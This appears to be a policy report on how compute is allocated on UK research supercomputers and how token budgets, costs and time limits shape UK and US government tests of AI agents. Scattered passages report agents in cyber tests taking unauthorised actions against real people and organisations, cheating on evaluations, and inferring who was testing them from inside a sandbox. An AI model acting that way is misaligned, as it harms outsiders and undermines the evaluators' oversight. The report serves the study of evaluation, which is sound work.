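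### How allocation decides whom the machines serve

When computing time is free and demand exceeds supply, the rules for allocating it matter as much as the number of chips. An AIRR applicant chooses an application route, describes a project and requests a number of GPU hours. An award lets the project use those hours within a fixed period, usually without reserving particular chips. To run something, the researchers submit a job, and a scheduling program starts it once enough chips are available.

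The government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, sets limits for three routes. The last column below converts each limit into the number of chips a project could keep running for the whole period. Sovereign AI's limit has no stated period, so the table assumes a year.

| Route | Intended users | Limit in GPU hours | Period | Chips running constantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | first-time users, tests of code | 10,000 | 3 months | about 5 |
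| Rapid Access | small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 | 3 months | about 9 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | larger research teams | 150,000 | 6 months | about 34 |
| Sovereign AI | start-ups that the fund supports | 1 million | 1 year (assumed) | about 114 |

A start-up with the largest award can use 100 times as many hours as a newcomer on the Gateway route. Bristol named six start-ups that would receive computing time in the first round. If each got the maximum, they would together use about an eighth of Isambard-AI's hours for a year.

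DSIT intends the differences. One of its principles for AIRR is "inclusivity, but not equality", meaning that anyone can apply but the largest awards go to a few ambitious projects. It complains that British supercomputer managers used to care more about keeping their machines full than about the results. These aims conflict when, for example, hundreds of small jobs fill Isambard-AI and a researcher needs 2,000 GPUs at once. The scheduler has to hold back new work until 2,000 GPUs are free, so those that finish first stand idle. If the 2,000 GPUs wait six hours on average, the machine loses 12,000 GPU hours, more than a Gateway award. A manager judged on utilisation will therefore prefer the small jobs.

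Ministers can also influence what the supercomputers are used for by choosing research subjects. The first call for early users of Isambard-AI, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025), was open to fundamental AI research, biology, new materials, and defence and national security. An AI safety project could have applied under the first or last subject, but safety was not a separate priority. On the ordinary routes, applicants must aim to benefit the UK, and the qualifying activities are all forms of research or product development. Someone who wants to check a company's claims about its model can present the work as research, but must then compete with projects that promise new drugs or new businesses.

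### The share reserved for oversight

British ministers have promised computing time for government testing since AIRR began. In November 2023 they said that the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute (AISI), would have priority access to Isambard-AI and Dawn. The 2025 roadmap goes further, promising AISI and Sovereign AI a dedicated track each and letting them decide how to use it. AISI is to use its time for evaluations, red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and analysing the risks of frontier models.

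DSIT did not say in the roadmap how large AISI's track would be. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary's statement to Parliament, repeats the promise of dedicated access but also gives no number. This makes the promise hard to check. Parliament can find out how many chips Isambard-AI has, but it can't tell from these documents how many of them AISI gets, or whether AISI's share shrank when the start-ups' share doubled.

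One percent of Isambard-AI is about 54 chips, or about 477,000 GPU hours a year. That would be plenty for some of AISI's work. An experiment that retrains a small open-weight model on eight chips for a day uses 192 GPU hours, so 1% of the machine could run almost 2,500 such experiments a year. Testing a large model many times on long tasks, with large token budgets, can use far more.

NSF describes NAIRR as a service for researchers, educators and students, and does not mention a comparable reservation for federal agencies that test AI. Bruch lists interpretability (the study of how models work inside), security and trust among the programme's goals, so academic safety researchers can apply. An American tester without its own chips would have to apply like everyone else, rent a machine, or make a separate arrangement with the Department of Energy.

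Testers may find it harder to get computing time when they need it than to get enough hours in total. A company may give a government only a few weeks to examine a model before release, or someone may publish a powerful open-weight model without warning. A research call that takes months to decide is too slow in either case. AISI might need several hundred chips for three weeks and very few for the next two months. The managers of a shared machine can offer that only if they leave chips idle between tests or fill the gaps with research jobs they are allowed to interrupt.

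## How computing budgets change what a government test finds

AISI's need for compute depends partly on how long its testers let a model work before stopping it. More inference compute can raise a model's score, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported in July 2026 that newer models gain more from it than older ones. A government that sets the limit too low can therefore mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one, but raising the limit makes each run of the test more expensive.

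### How an agent takes a test

The expensive tests mostly involve agents. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line, so that it can operate a computer as well as write text. In a typical cyber test, the agent has to break into a computer that the testers have set up and find a "flag", a string of characters hidden there. The test runs as follows:

1. The testers build the target and the agent's own workspace inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment on computers they control.
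2. A program called a scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools it can use.
3. The model writes some reasoning and a command. The scaffold runs the command and sends back the result.
4. The model reads the whole record so far and writes its next command. It may go round this loop hundreds of times.
5. If the record grows too long for the model to read at once, the model writes a summary that replaces the older parts. Testers call this compaction.
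6. The run ends when the agent finds the flag, stops making progress or uses up its token budget, the number of tokens it may process.

Most of the tokens go on rereading. Suppose that each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. After 100 steps the record is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read it 100 times as it grew:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens

Real agents show the same pattern. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) measured 60 agent tasks and found that 99.1% of the tokens were input and the rest were the model's own writing. The smallest task used 52,000 tokens. The largest used 8.4 million over 103 calls to the model, or about 80,000 tokens a call.

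When a run fails, the agent may have been unable to do the task, or the testers may have stopped it on the way to a solution. The log shows whether the budget ran out, but the testers can only find out what the agent would have done next by running it for longer.

They also have to decide how to divide the tokens. With 50 million, they can give the agent one long attempt or ten attempts of 5 million each. A long attempt leaves time to explore and correct mistakes, while several short ones give the agent fresh starts if it goes wrong early. If a model needs about 20 million tokens to succeed at a task, the ten short attempts will nearly all fail, while the long one has a good chance. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that agent tasks behave roughly like this. The number of tokens needed to succeed at any one task falls within a fairly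 narrow range, so extra short attempts can't replace a longer one.

### Cyber tasks at 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, tight limits had little effect on test results, because models given more tokens mostly kept losing track of what they had done or failing to recover from errors. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI and Irregular, an outside evaluator, had each run a selection of their private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the loop.

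AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. As a formula:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(token budget)

Here a sets the starting level and b is the gain from each doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 points. Because each equal gain requires doubling the tokens, gaining another 30 points at the same rate would take 5.6 more doublings, for a total of about 2.4 billion tokens.

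Jorgensen and colleagues' work on individual tasks helps explain the steady gains. If each task needs a number of tokens within its own narrow range, and those ranges are spread fairly evenly over the logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget lets models solve about as many new tasks as the previous doubling did. In AISI's study, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, AISI would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

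The study used too few runs to measure success rates precisely, and it covered only cyber tasks. AISI also could not fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffold's, although older models gained less with the same type of scaffold.

### The 32-step network

Short cyber tasks each test one skill, but a real attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an agent must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking data from a protected database. The network has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

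*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% in relative terms, and results were still improving at that point. To get this improvement, an operator needs only money for the extra tokens, not special skill. A 59% gain on Opus 4.6's 9.8 steps would be 15.6, consistent with the average of 16 that AISI later published for that model.

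No model finished the network in that study, and the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished all 32 in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. The following month, a newer version of the model finished in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By July, no model AISI tested had completed the network on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A government that had limited its tests to 10 million tokens, already a large budget by earlier standards, would have reported that no model could carry out the attack.

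### Seven benchmarks, including one where compute did not help

Hacking suits agents because they can see at once whether a command has worked. To test whether the pattern holds outside hacking, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). They added AISI's existing results from the short cyber tasks and The Last Ones, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

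Each of the six models tried every task on the public benchmarks ten times. It was told whether each answer was correct in only five of those attempts. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second AI model ended the attempt if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

The table gives the average gain from raising the budget from the top of its usual range to the study's limit. The last column shows the share of unsuccessful runs that used up even the larger budget, calculated from the paper's figures for attempts with feedback.

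| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain (percentage points) | Unsuccessful runs that ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 8% |
| TerminalBench | tasks on a command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 39% |
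| SWE-Bench Pro | repairs to real software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1% |
| HealthBench | medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | under 1% |

Tokens matter for software tasks too, but the gains are small because testers already allow many tokens and most of the improvement comes at lower budgets. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Some published TerminalBench results come from limits equivalent to less than 1 million tokens.

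By contrast, HealthBench scores barely changed when the limit was raised to more than 600 times the usual budget, which is tiny. The test gives a model a medical conversation and scores its reply against a list of points that doctors drew up. The model has no tools and nothing to check its answer against, whereas a coding agent can run its code to see whether it works. AISI thinks this is why compute helped so little. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious and say the scaffold or the AI grader could also be responsible. In either case, a tester can use a small budget for this benchmark with little risk. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, likewise considers a single score at a reasonable budget good enough if scores barely rise with more compute (METR, 2026).

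The last column of the table also shows that runs can fail for reasons other than too small a budget. At the study's high limits, most unsuccessful runs outside TerminalBench ended before using up their budget because the model kept giving the same answer. A different scaffold might have improved these results, but a bigger token budget alone probably wouldn't have.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Using ten attempts raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. These figures count the ten attempts as a success if any one of them is right. That is fair for hacking, where finding the flag proves the method worked, but with an exam question someone still has to pick the right answer out of ten. The newer models benefited less from dividing the tokens among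 ten attempts, and three of them did slightly worse on FrontierMath that way, although the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems.

Newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving them more consistently. They also used fewer tokens per solution on four of the six benchmarks that allowed this comparison, but the saving was less regular. An evaluation budget that was adequate for last year's models may be too small for this year's, because the new abilities appear on tasks that take the most tokens. But according to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

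Readers of published scores usually can't tell whether the computing budget was adequate. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 model announcements, leaderboards and papers that reported results on the five public benchmarks, and found that 42 gave no token limit.

### How tokens grow with the length of a task

A tester who wants to choose a budget in advance needs some idea of what a task will take. AISI compared the number of tokens with the time that a skilled person would need, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. For each task it took the cheapest successful run by any model, which comes closest to the least work the task requires. The relation is a power law:

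tokens ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task twice as long takes twice as many tokens if k is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if k is 0.7. In AISI's round numbers, a task that takes a person a minute takes thousands of tokens, an hour's task takes millions, and a week's task takes billions.

The round numbers rise much faster than the formula allows. An hour is 60 minutes, and a working week is about 40 hours, so the formula gives:

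minute to hour: 60^0.7 ≈ 18 times the tokens, up to 60^1.0 = 60 times

hour to week: 40^0.7 ≈ 13 times the tokens, up to 40^1.0 = 40 times

The round numbers rise about a thousandfold at each stage. The Last Ones fits the formula better. AISI estimates that it would take an expert about 20 hours, and the smallest budget on which a model completed it was 30 million tokens. Scaling from that result, an hour's work would take 1.5 million to 4 million tokens and a week's work 50 million to 60 million, far short of billions. The figure in the billions for a week's work may be closer to what agents actually use on very long jobs than to the minimum they need. AISI mentions that one model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, to make progress that would have taken an engineer weeks. AISI has not yet published the full analysis,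 so planners should treat the billions as a possible requirement rather than a forecast.

Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined coding tasks that experts had rated by how long a professional would need. The correlation between those ratings and the tokens used was only 0.32, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely. About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. This study counted all the tokens that agents used, including wasted ones, while AISI looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. The two results are compatible, but the weaker correlation is the relevant one for drawing up a budget, which has to cover wasted tokens too.

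Even the estimates of how long these tasks take people are uncertain. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that The Last Ones would take a person 14 hours, and AISI later raised the estimate to 20. AISI has timed people on a little over a third of its short cyber tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

### The same models with two time horizons

A fixed computing budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so it strongly affects a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI uses 80%. It plots each model's successes and failures against how long each task takes a human, fits an S-shaped curve that falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length where the curve crosses 80%.

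The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The same increase raised one slightly older model's horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. The horizon also appears to grow about 60% faster from one model to the next at the higher limit.

The budget grew 20-fold and the horizon sevenfold. If tokens were the only obstacle, the power law would imply a horizon at least 20 times as long, so something else must also be limiting the models. The 14-hour estimate is also less certain than the 2-hour one. AISI wrote in May that the longest task in its cyber suite took 12 hours and that only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is longer than any task it tested.

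AISI had good reason to use the low limit, because without it the newest models succeeded on almost every task. Their performance never fell off, so AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit also let AISI compare models over several years on equal terms. The low-budget results therefore measure the pace of progress, and they help show what attackers with little money could do with a model. Assessing what a well-funded attacker could do requires the high-budget result.

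### What a test costs

AISI reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that rate, a set of 100 very long tasks would cost:

$10 ÷ 50 million tokens = $0.20 per million tokens

1,000 million tokens × $0.20 per million = $200 for a billion-token run

$200 × 100 tasks × 10 attempts = $200,000

This estimate is probably too low because the $10 appears to be an average over all the runs, including those where the agent found the flag early and stopped well before 50 million tokens. AISI's most expensive run cost just under $60. If that run used its full budget, the price was about $1.20 per million tokens, and the same set of tests would cost $1.2 million. Irregular's costs varied just as much, from under $1 for an easy challenge to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

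Caching can greatly reduce the price of a test. When an agent sends its whole record back to the model, the provider can reuse its earlier processing and charge less. Suppose a provider charges $5 per million tokens for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. In the proportions *AgentDecarbonizer* measured, with 94.6% of input cached, a million tokens would cost about $0.96, compared with $5.18 without caching. A tester whose software changes the start of the record at every step could lose the discount and pay about five times as much for the same test.

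The number of attempts matters as much as the price. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, a sample so small that the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. If it had succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, the range would be about 21% to 40%, but the test would have cost ten times as much.

The largest unknown is how many tokens long tasks will need. An hour-long task that needs 3 million tokens costs $0.60 at AISI's average rate. Under the power law, a week-long task would cost between $8 and $24 per attempt. If it instead needs 3 billion tokens, each attempt would cost $600.

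These sums are all small compared with the £225 million that Isambard-AI cost, and almost any government can afford a single test of one model. But an agency has to repeat the test for each important model, in several fields and sometimes for several versions of the same model. METR argues that the cost of a run should also include everything else the AI agent uses besides tokens, such as the experiments it carries out. Someone also has to check successful runs for cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

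### Ways to spend less

Irregular suggests using the cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that are unlikely to succeed. Testers could set the budget near the point where the cost per success is lowest.

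This works well for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can mislead a safety tester. In AISI's example of 5% success at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, an average price of $0.20 per million gives:

2 million tokens: $0.40 ÷ 0.05 = $8 per success

50 million tokens: $10 ÷ 0.30 = $33 per success

The short runs find more for the computing power they use, but they would miss every task that needs more than 2 million tokens, and those are likely the tasks a government most wants to know about.

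AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that reduces how many times evaluators repeat each task. Evaluators normally plan the same number of attempts for every task and complete them all, even when the result is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that optstop calculates, after each attempt, a range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops when the range is narrow enough or has stopped changing, and otherwise continues to the planned end. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes the statistics behind it. In a trial with 200 questions and ten planned attempts at each, optstop cut the 2,000 attempts by 57% to 97% without changing the overall conclusions.

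Savings will probably be smaller on real agent tests than on the public benchmarks where AISI tried optstop, such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, whose questions are fairly short. A cyber test with only five attempts per task has fewer attempts to cut, and the tool can't shorten an individual run. Stopping early is riskiest when success is rare but serious. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 200 attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 95% of the time, so optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

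Testers would save far more if they could predict the results of long runs from short ones. Jorgensen and colleagues compared a full evaluation with a much smaller sample, in which they stopped every run at 1 million tokens. If the sample's 20 runs are the total for each model, the maximum token use is:

full evaluation: 107 tasks × 5 runs × 50 million = 26.75 billion tokens

small sample: 20 runs × 1 million = 20 million tokens

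The small sample was enough to tell one generation of models from the next, using less than a thousandth of the tokens, but it could not reliably show which new tasks the later models would solve. A government can learn with little compute that a model is better than its predecessor, but it needs long runs to learn whether the model can do something no earlier one could.

An agent may also work differently in a short run than at the start of a long one. METR points out that a worker who expects to have a day plans differently from one who expects to have a week, and an agent may do the same if it knows its budget. Researchers often draw a capability curve by recording when each success came in a single long run. If the agent planned for 50 million tokens, the curve may understate what it could have done with a budget of 1 million.

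AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test, beyond which more tokens no longer let a model complete new tasks. It has to exceed that budget at least once to find it. Runs with small token budgets are therefore most useful for deciding where to use large ones.

### Secure machines for the tests

Even when a closed model runs on the company's chips, the agent's commands run on machines the tester provides, mostly ordinary servers rather than AI chips. A test of 100 tasks with ten attempts each needs 1,000 fresh environments, and each environment contains several computers if it simulates a network. The environments have to run for many hours, record everything the agent does and isolate it from the tester's other systems. The tester also has to keep the tasks from leaking, because a model that has seen them in training may remember the answers.

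Testers often remove a model's restrictions to find out the most it can do. AISI can ask companies to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and until the summer of 2026 it routinely gave agents in cyber tests internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case in which some agents used that access to take unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing and found no evidence of lasting harm. It concluded that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved, and that it had lacked a monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

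AISI has since begun adding finer controls on network traffic, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task has a solution within the rules. An agent with an impossible task and a large computing budget has plenty of time to look for a way round the rules. AISI has also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

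Tighter security can make a test less realistic. An attacker's agent would have access to the open internet, so an agent tested without it may perform worse than it would in real use. A closed environment may also look like a test to the agent. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox worked out which organisation was running it, despite measures intended to prevent this. Testers can supply copies of the tools and websites an agent is likely to need, but they have to build and update those copies.

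Frontier models can help to secure the machines as well. AISI's engineers used them to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. One model found a flaw that could let an ordinary user reach other people's data, and the engineers fixed it. The exercise used less than £1,000 worth of tokens. The greater demand was on the time of AISI's most experienced engineers, who had to separate the few important warnings from the many false ones.

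## American federal testing: company cooperation and a small budget

AISI's American counterpart is a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The centre cannot make a company hand over a model, and Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2026. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, has also had a role in federal testing and is to test AI models with classified benchmarks.

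The centre opened as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Federal agencies had to follow, so the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA's leaders pushed staff to adopt the new term faster. Some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

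### Agreements with five developers

CAISI tests closed models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026.

The agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). By testing these alongside the public versions, CAISI can measure separately how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work.

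Most of the inference in these tests presumably runs on chips the developer owns or rents, while CAISI supplies the tasks, the sandboxes and the people who read the results. This costs the government little, but it lets the developer control how many agents can run at once. It may also let the developer see the test questions, unless the two sides agree otherwise.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release, including some that were still unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. That is a lot for a small office, but the number doesn't show how thorough the tests were, because an evaluation that stops each agent at 2 million tokens counts the same as one that allows 50 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the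 original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* limits the centre to leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The centre is also supposed to act as the industry's main contact in government, help write voluntary standards, and resist foreign rules that it considers burdensome to American companies. These other duties are awkward to combine with testing, because CAISI examines the same companies that it promotes abroad.

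### Chinese models that anyone can download

CAISI can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. It can download the weights, run them on machines it controls and publish what it finds. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in May 2026 an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It has since assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

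CAISI can also retrain a model if it has the weights, or look for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. NIST lists backdoors in foreign systems among the centre's concerns.

For these tests CAISI has to find the chips itself, but it doesn't need many. Suppose that one copy of a large model occupies 16 chips, and that CAISI rents them for 30 days at $3 an hour each:

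16 chips × 720 hours × $3 = $34,560

One copy can serve several agents at once, and a tester in a hurry could rent ten copies for about $350,000. The main drawback is that CAISI can start only when the weights are public, and by then anyone else can get them too.

The centre might be quicker to publish a Chinese model's faults than an American one's, because NIST also wants it to track the competition between American and foreign AI and to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. Outsiders can check these assessments by downloading the same weights and repeating the tests, which they can't do for an unreleased model from OpenAI.

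### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic was holding back its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking abilities. NSA and CAISI had access to it, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who should do the testing, and adds that the administration seemed to prefer the spy agencies.

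President Trump settled much of the argument in NSA's favour on 2 June, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. He told NSA, CISA and the Treasury to set up the following process within 60 days, in consultation with NIST and others:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
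2. A developer with a new model can ask the government whether it meets the threshold.
3. The director of NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences before hackers have it.

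The 30 days end when the partners get the model. General release may come later, so officials could have more than 30 days before it if the developer lets them keep testing. However, the period is "up to" 30 days, so a developer can offer less, such as a week.

The order gives CAISI a smaller role than its experience might suggest. NIST's director helps design the process but is not on the list of officials whom NSA must consult about a particular model. The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was ordinary at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

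The order also rules out using its process to create a licence or any other mandatory approval. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation, thinks the process is only partly voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) reports his objection that a company can decline to hand over its model but can't decline the label, which NSA awards using a benchmark that the company "can't see or contest". His objection holds once a model is released, because NSA can then buy access like anyone else. Before release, a company that stays out can probably avoid the label, because NSA can't measure a model it has no way to use.

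CISA may not be able to do its share. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have to develop the benchmarks.

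### What testers can do in 30 days

The Congressional Research Service also warned that the review might be too short to identify the risks. That depends on how long the agents work, which can be roughly estimated from the tokens they write. Reading tokens is fast, especially when the provider has cached them, but a model writes one token at a time. In the agent tasks described in the previous section, the model's own writing made up about 0.9% of all tokens. If a large model writes 50 tokens per second:

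50 million tokens × 0.9% ÷ 50 per second = 9,000 seconds, or 2.5 hours

1 billion tokens × 0.9% ÷ 50 per second = 180,000 seconds, or 50 hours

These are minimum times, because the agent also has to wait for its commands to finish. Suppose testers spend ten of the 30 days connecting the model and checking their software, ten running the main tests, and ten reading the logs and writing up the results. That leaves 240 hours for the runs.

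Running AISI's set of 107 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens, takes 535 runs. At 2.5 hours each, that is about 1,340 hours, so six agents working in parallel would finish within the ten days. The tokens would cost about $5,000 at AISI's average of $10 a run. A set of 100 very long tasks, with ten attempts at each and a billion tokens per attempt, takes 50,000 hours. Testers would need more than 200 agents running day and night for the ten days. A large developer could supply that many but might not want to just before a launch.

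Running more agents at once doesn't help when each test depends on the result of the last. When an agent fails, a good tester reads the log, fixes whatever got in the way (a missing tool, a badly written instruction) and tries again. Ten days allow dozens of rounds if each run takes 2.5 hours, but only four if each takes 50 hours. So 30 days is plenty of time to repeat a known set of tests on a new model, but much too short to find the most the model can do on jobs that would take a person weeks.

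Classified tests take longer to arrange because someone has to install the model in a protected facility and provide the chips to run it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" could mean running a version inside a government environment or using the company's own service. NSA has not said which it has for unreleased models. If each new model needs a fresh installation, much of the month could pass before the first test.

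### Three months of confusion

Ten days after the order said it created no licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts the episode and adds that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system because developers have good reason to volunteer for testing if officials can get a model withdrawn by other means.

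The withdrawal also hurt the government's own testers. Defense One reports that parts of NSA temporarily lost access to one of the models, Mythos 5. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on military uses, and the two sides were in court. NSA kept using Anthropic's models under special exceptions. An agency that relies on a company's goodwill and servers can lose access because of a dispute that doesn't involve the agency.

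Meanwhile the public was learning less. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (summarised in Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The halt seems to have been partial or temporary, because NIST's site lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released a week after the Journal's report. The site lists no comparable assessment of a new American model, though CAISI does write about methods, including how agents cheat in evaluations. In July NIST introduced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

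Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials went through the final version with companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, and companies that weren't invited did not know its contents, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026).

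Officials told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models. On the same day, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the whole planet to prefer American open models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Leaving open models out of the programme is hard to justify on security grounds. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

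Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the concentration of executive power, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides struck an agreement that month, but on 30 October the government refused to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) breaks down the 60 pages that officials found and withheld:

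| Record | Pages | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | 31 July |
| Draft of an executive order, which officials cite for their legal authority | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners had clearance | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

Even without the documents, the list shows that officials were deciding who could have early access to a covered model while they were still writing the rules, because the first message about trusted partners dates from five weeks before the framework was finished. The messages also show that the programme is in use. In late August, Tim Kosiba, an NSA deputy director, had said his agency wanted "access to all the models", but he would not say whether any company had given it an unreleased one.

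At the end of September, Trump met the heads of several large AI companies and then announced another voluntary safety pact. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the withheld documents.

### Ten million dollars

CAISI's $10 million has to cover staff, computing and everything else. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorise twice as much, $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calls for at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, and cites a proposal from the America First Policy Institute for $50 million to $100 million.

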